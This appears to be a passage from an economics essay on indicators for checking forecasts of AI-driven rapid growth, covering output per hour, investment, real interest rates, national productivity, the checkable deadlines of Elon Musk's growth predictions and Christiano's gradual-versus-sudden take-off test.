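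Falling wages would also lower prices without any gain in productivity, so the next indicator is output per hour. In the first three years of the example, the fast half's output grows by 18 percent a year and its hours fall by 6 percent a year. An industry whose output is flat while its hours fall by 14 percent would pass the threshold, but it might only be filling old orders or sending work to contractors. Output and hours therefore need to be checked separately, across a list of industries chosen in advance.

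### Reading investment and interest rates

The investment threshold comes from the growth formula for an economy in which capital and output grow together. If firms need $2 of capital for each $1 of yearly output, a third less than they need today, growth of 12 percent requires investing 34 percent of output. Data centre spending alone is a poor substitute for total investment as a share of output. McKinsey Global Institute's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* finds that data centre spending tripled in the three years after ChatGPT came out, while total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP because other kinds of investment fell behind.

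Headlines about AI's contribution to growth can mislead in the same way. EconoTimes cites a report that AI-related capital spending added 1.39 percentage points to American growth in the year to September 2026. Furman put the data-centre boom's effect on the level of GDP at about 0.3 percent. The two figures cover different periods and types of spending, and the larger one probably also counts imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output.

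Wachter and Wachter use investment differently, to infer what investors must believe. The five largest American technology firms spent $155 billion on capital projects in 2022 and $380 billion in 2025, and the paper uses a forecast of $755 billion for 2026. Its model assumes that firms keep building until one more data centre would earn no profit. For spending on this scale to make sense, a boom would have to multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. Wachter and Wachter then suppose a 50 percent chance of such a boom in each of 2028 and 2029, which makes the chance of at least one 75 percent.

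This is the closest thing in the investment data to the forecast. The fast half would achieve a 2.7-fold gain in a little over four years. In the scenarios that Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises, the AI sector grows to between 8 and 39 percent of the economy, so even the largest falls short of half. But a single boom is only about one and a half doublings, and the spending is not evidence about a third doubling. The 50 percent share is part of the scenario and can't be inferred from the spending. Five firms afraid of falling behind one another may also build more than their own forecasts justify.

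Interest rates draw on the beliefs of many more people, since households that expect to be much richer save less. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use the standard formula

real interest rate = impatience + σ × expected growth

where σ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31. Real rates in their data have never exceeded 5 percent.

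In the three-year example, incomes grow by an average of 8.7 percent a year over ten years, so a ten-year real interest rate should be between 9 and 10 percent if everyone is certain of the forecast. If investors instead gave the example a 20 percent chance and otherwise expected growth of 2 percent, the same formula would put the rate at about 4 percent instead of 3. Government deficits could easily cause a one-point rise, so we couldn't tell from interest rates whether investors think the chance is 5 percent or 20, but we could tell if they were nearly certain.

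Chow and colleagues point out that rates could also rise if people expect AI to kill everyone, because they would have no reason to save. High real rates would be a better sign of expected growth if share prices and long-term investment were also high, although share prices can rise because investors expect profits to take a larger part of the same income.

### National productivity and the dates to check

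National output per hour should pass its threshold last, when few people would still doubt the forecast, but smaller increases are useful evidence before then. If the rest of the economy keeps improving by 1.5 percent a year, Hulten's rule implies that about a tenth of output is improving at the forecast's pace when national productivity growth is 4 percent, and a bit more than a fifth when it is 7 percent.

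The recent improvement in national productivity may not be a sign of AI-driven growth. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI's effect appears small so far and that the improvement probably comes from causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

None of these indicators can confirm repeated doubling until a second doubling has begun. A useful early sign would be research output that rises with computing power instead of the number of researchers. AI Frontiers suggests tracking this through patents, drug trials and the time from a project's start to its first patent filing. In May 2026, it reported no sign of such a rise.

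Elon Musk's prediction of double-digit growth can be tested sooner. Its deadline is 24 June 2027, according to the wording ForkLog reprinted. The Bureau of Economic Analysis should publish its first estimate of second-quarter growth at the end of July 2027. On the most generous reading, the prediction would come true if the economy grew at an annual rate of 10 percent for one quarter.

Musk no longer seems to expect it. On 18 September 2026 he guessed that AI would roughly double American growth in 2027, from about 2 to about 4 percent, "Maybe even more", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). Twelve days later he guessed more than 3.3 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026). The Federal Reserve's median projection was 2.4 percent, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s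 2027 AI forecast* (2026). The first estimate of full-year 2027 growth should come out in January 2028. Growth of 4 percent would bear out Musk's newer forecast and clearly contradict the older one.

His remark that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years can also be checked before its deadline, using Christiano's proposed test for telling a gradual AI take-off from a sudden one. In a gradual take-off, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of 19 percent a year. If output grew by only 4 percent in 2027, it would have to grow by about 24 percent in each of the next three years to double by the end of 2030. So without extraordinary growth in 2028, a one-year doubling around 2031 would have to be sudden.

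Yudkowsky doubts that a four-year doubling will come first, because he expects AI to have little effect on the economy until it is powerful enough to transform everything at once. On that view, ordinary growth figures in 2028 would not be reassuring. The forecast about half of output is gradual, and Christiano's test is too demanding for it, because with an elasticity of 0.5 the whole economy takes between seven and eight years to double for the first time.
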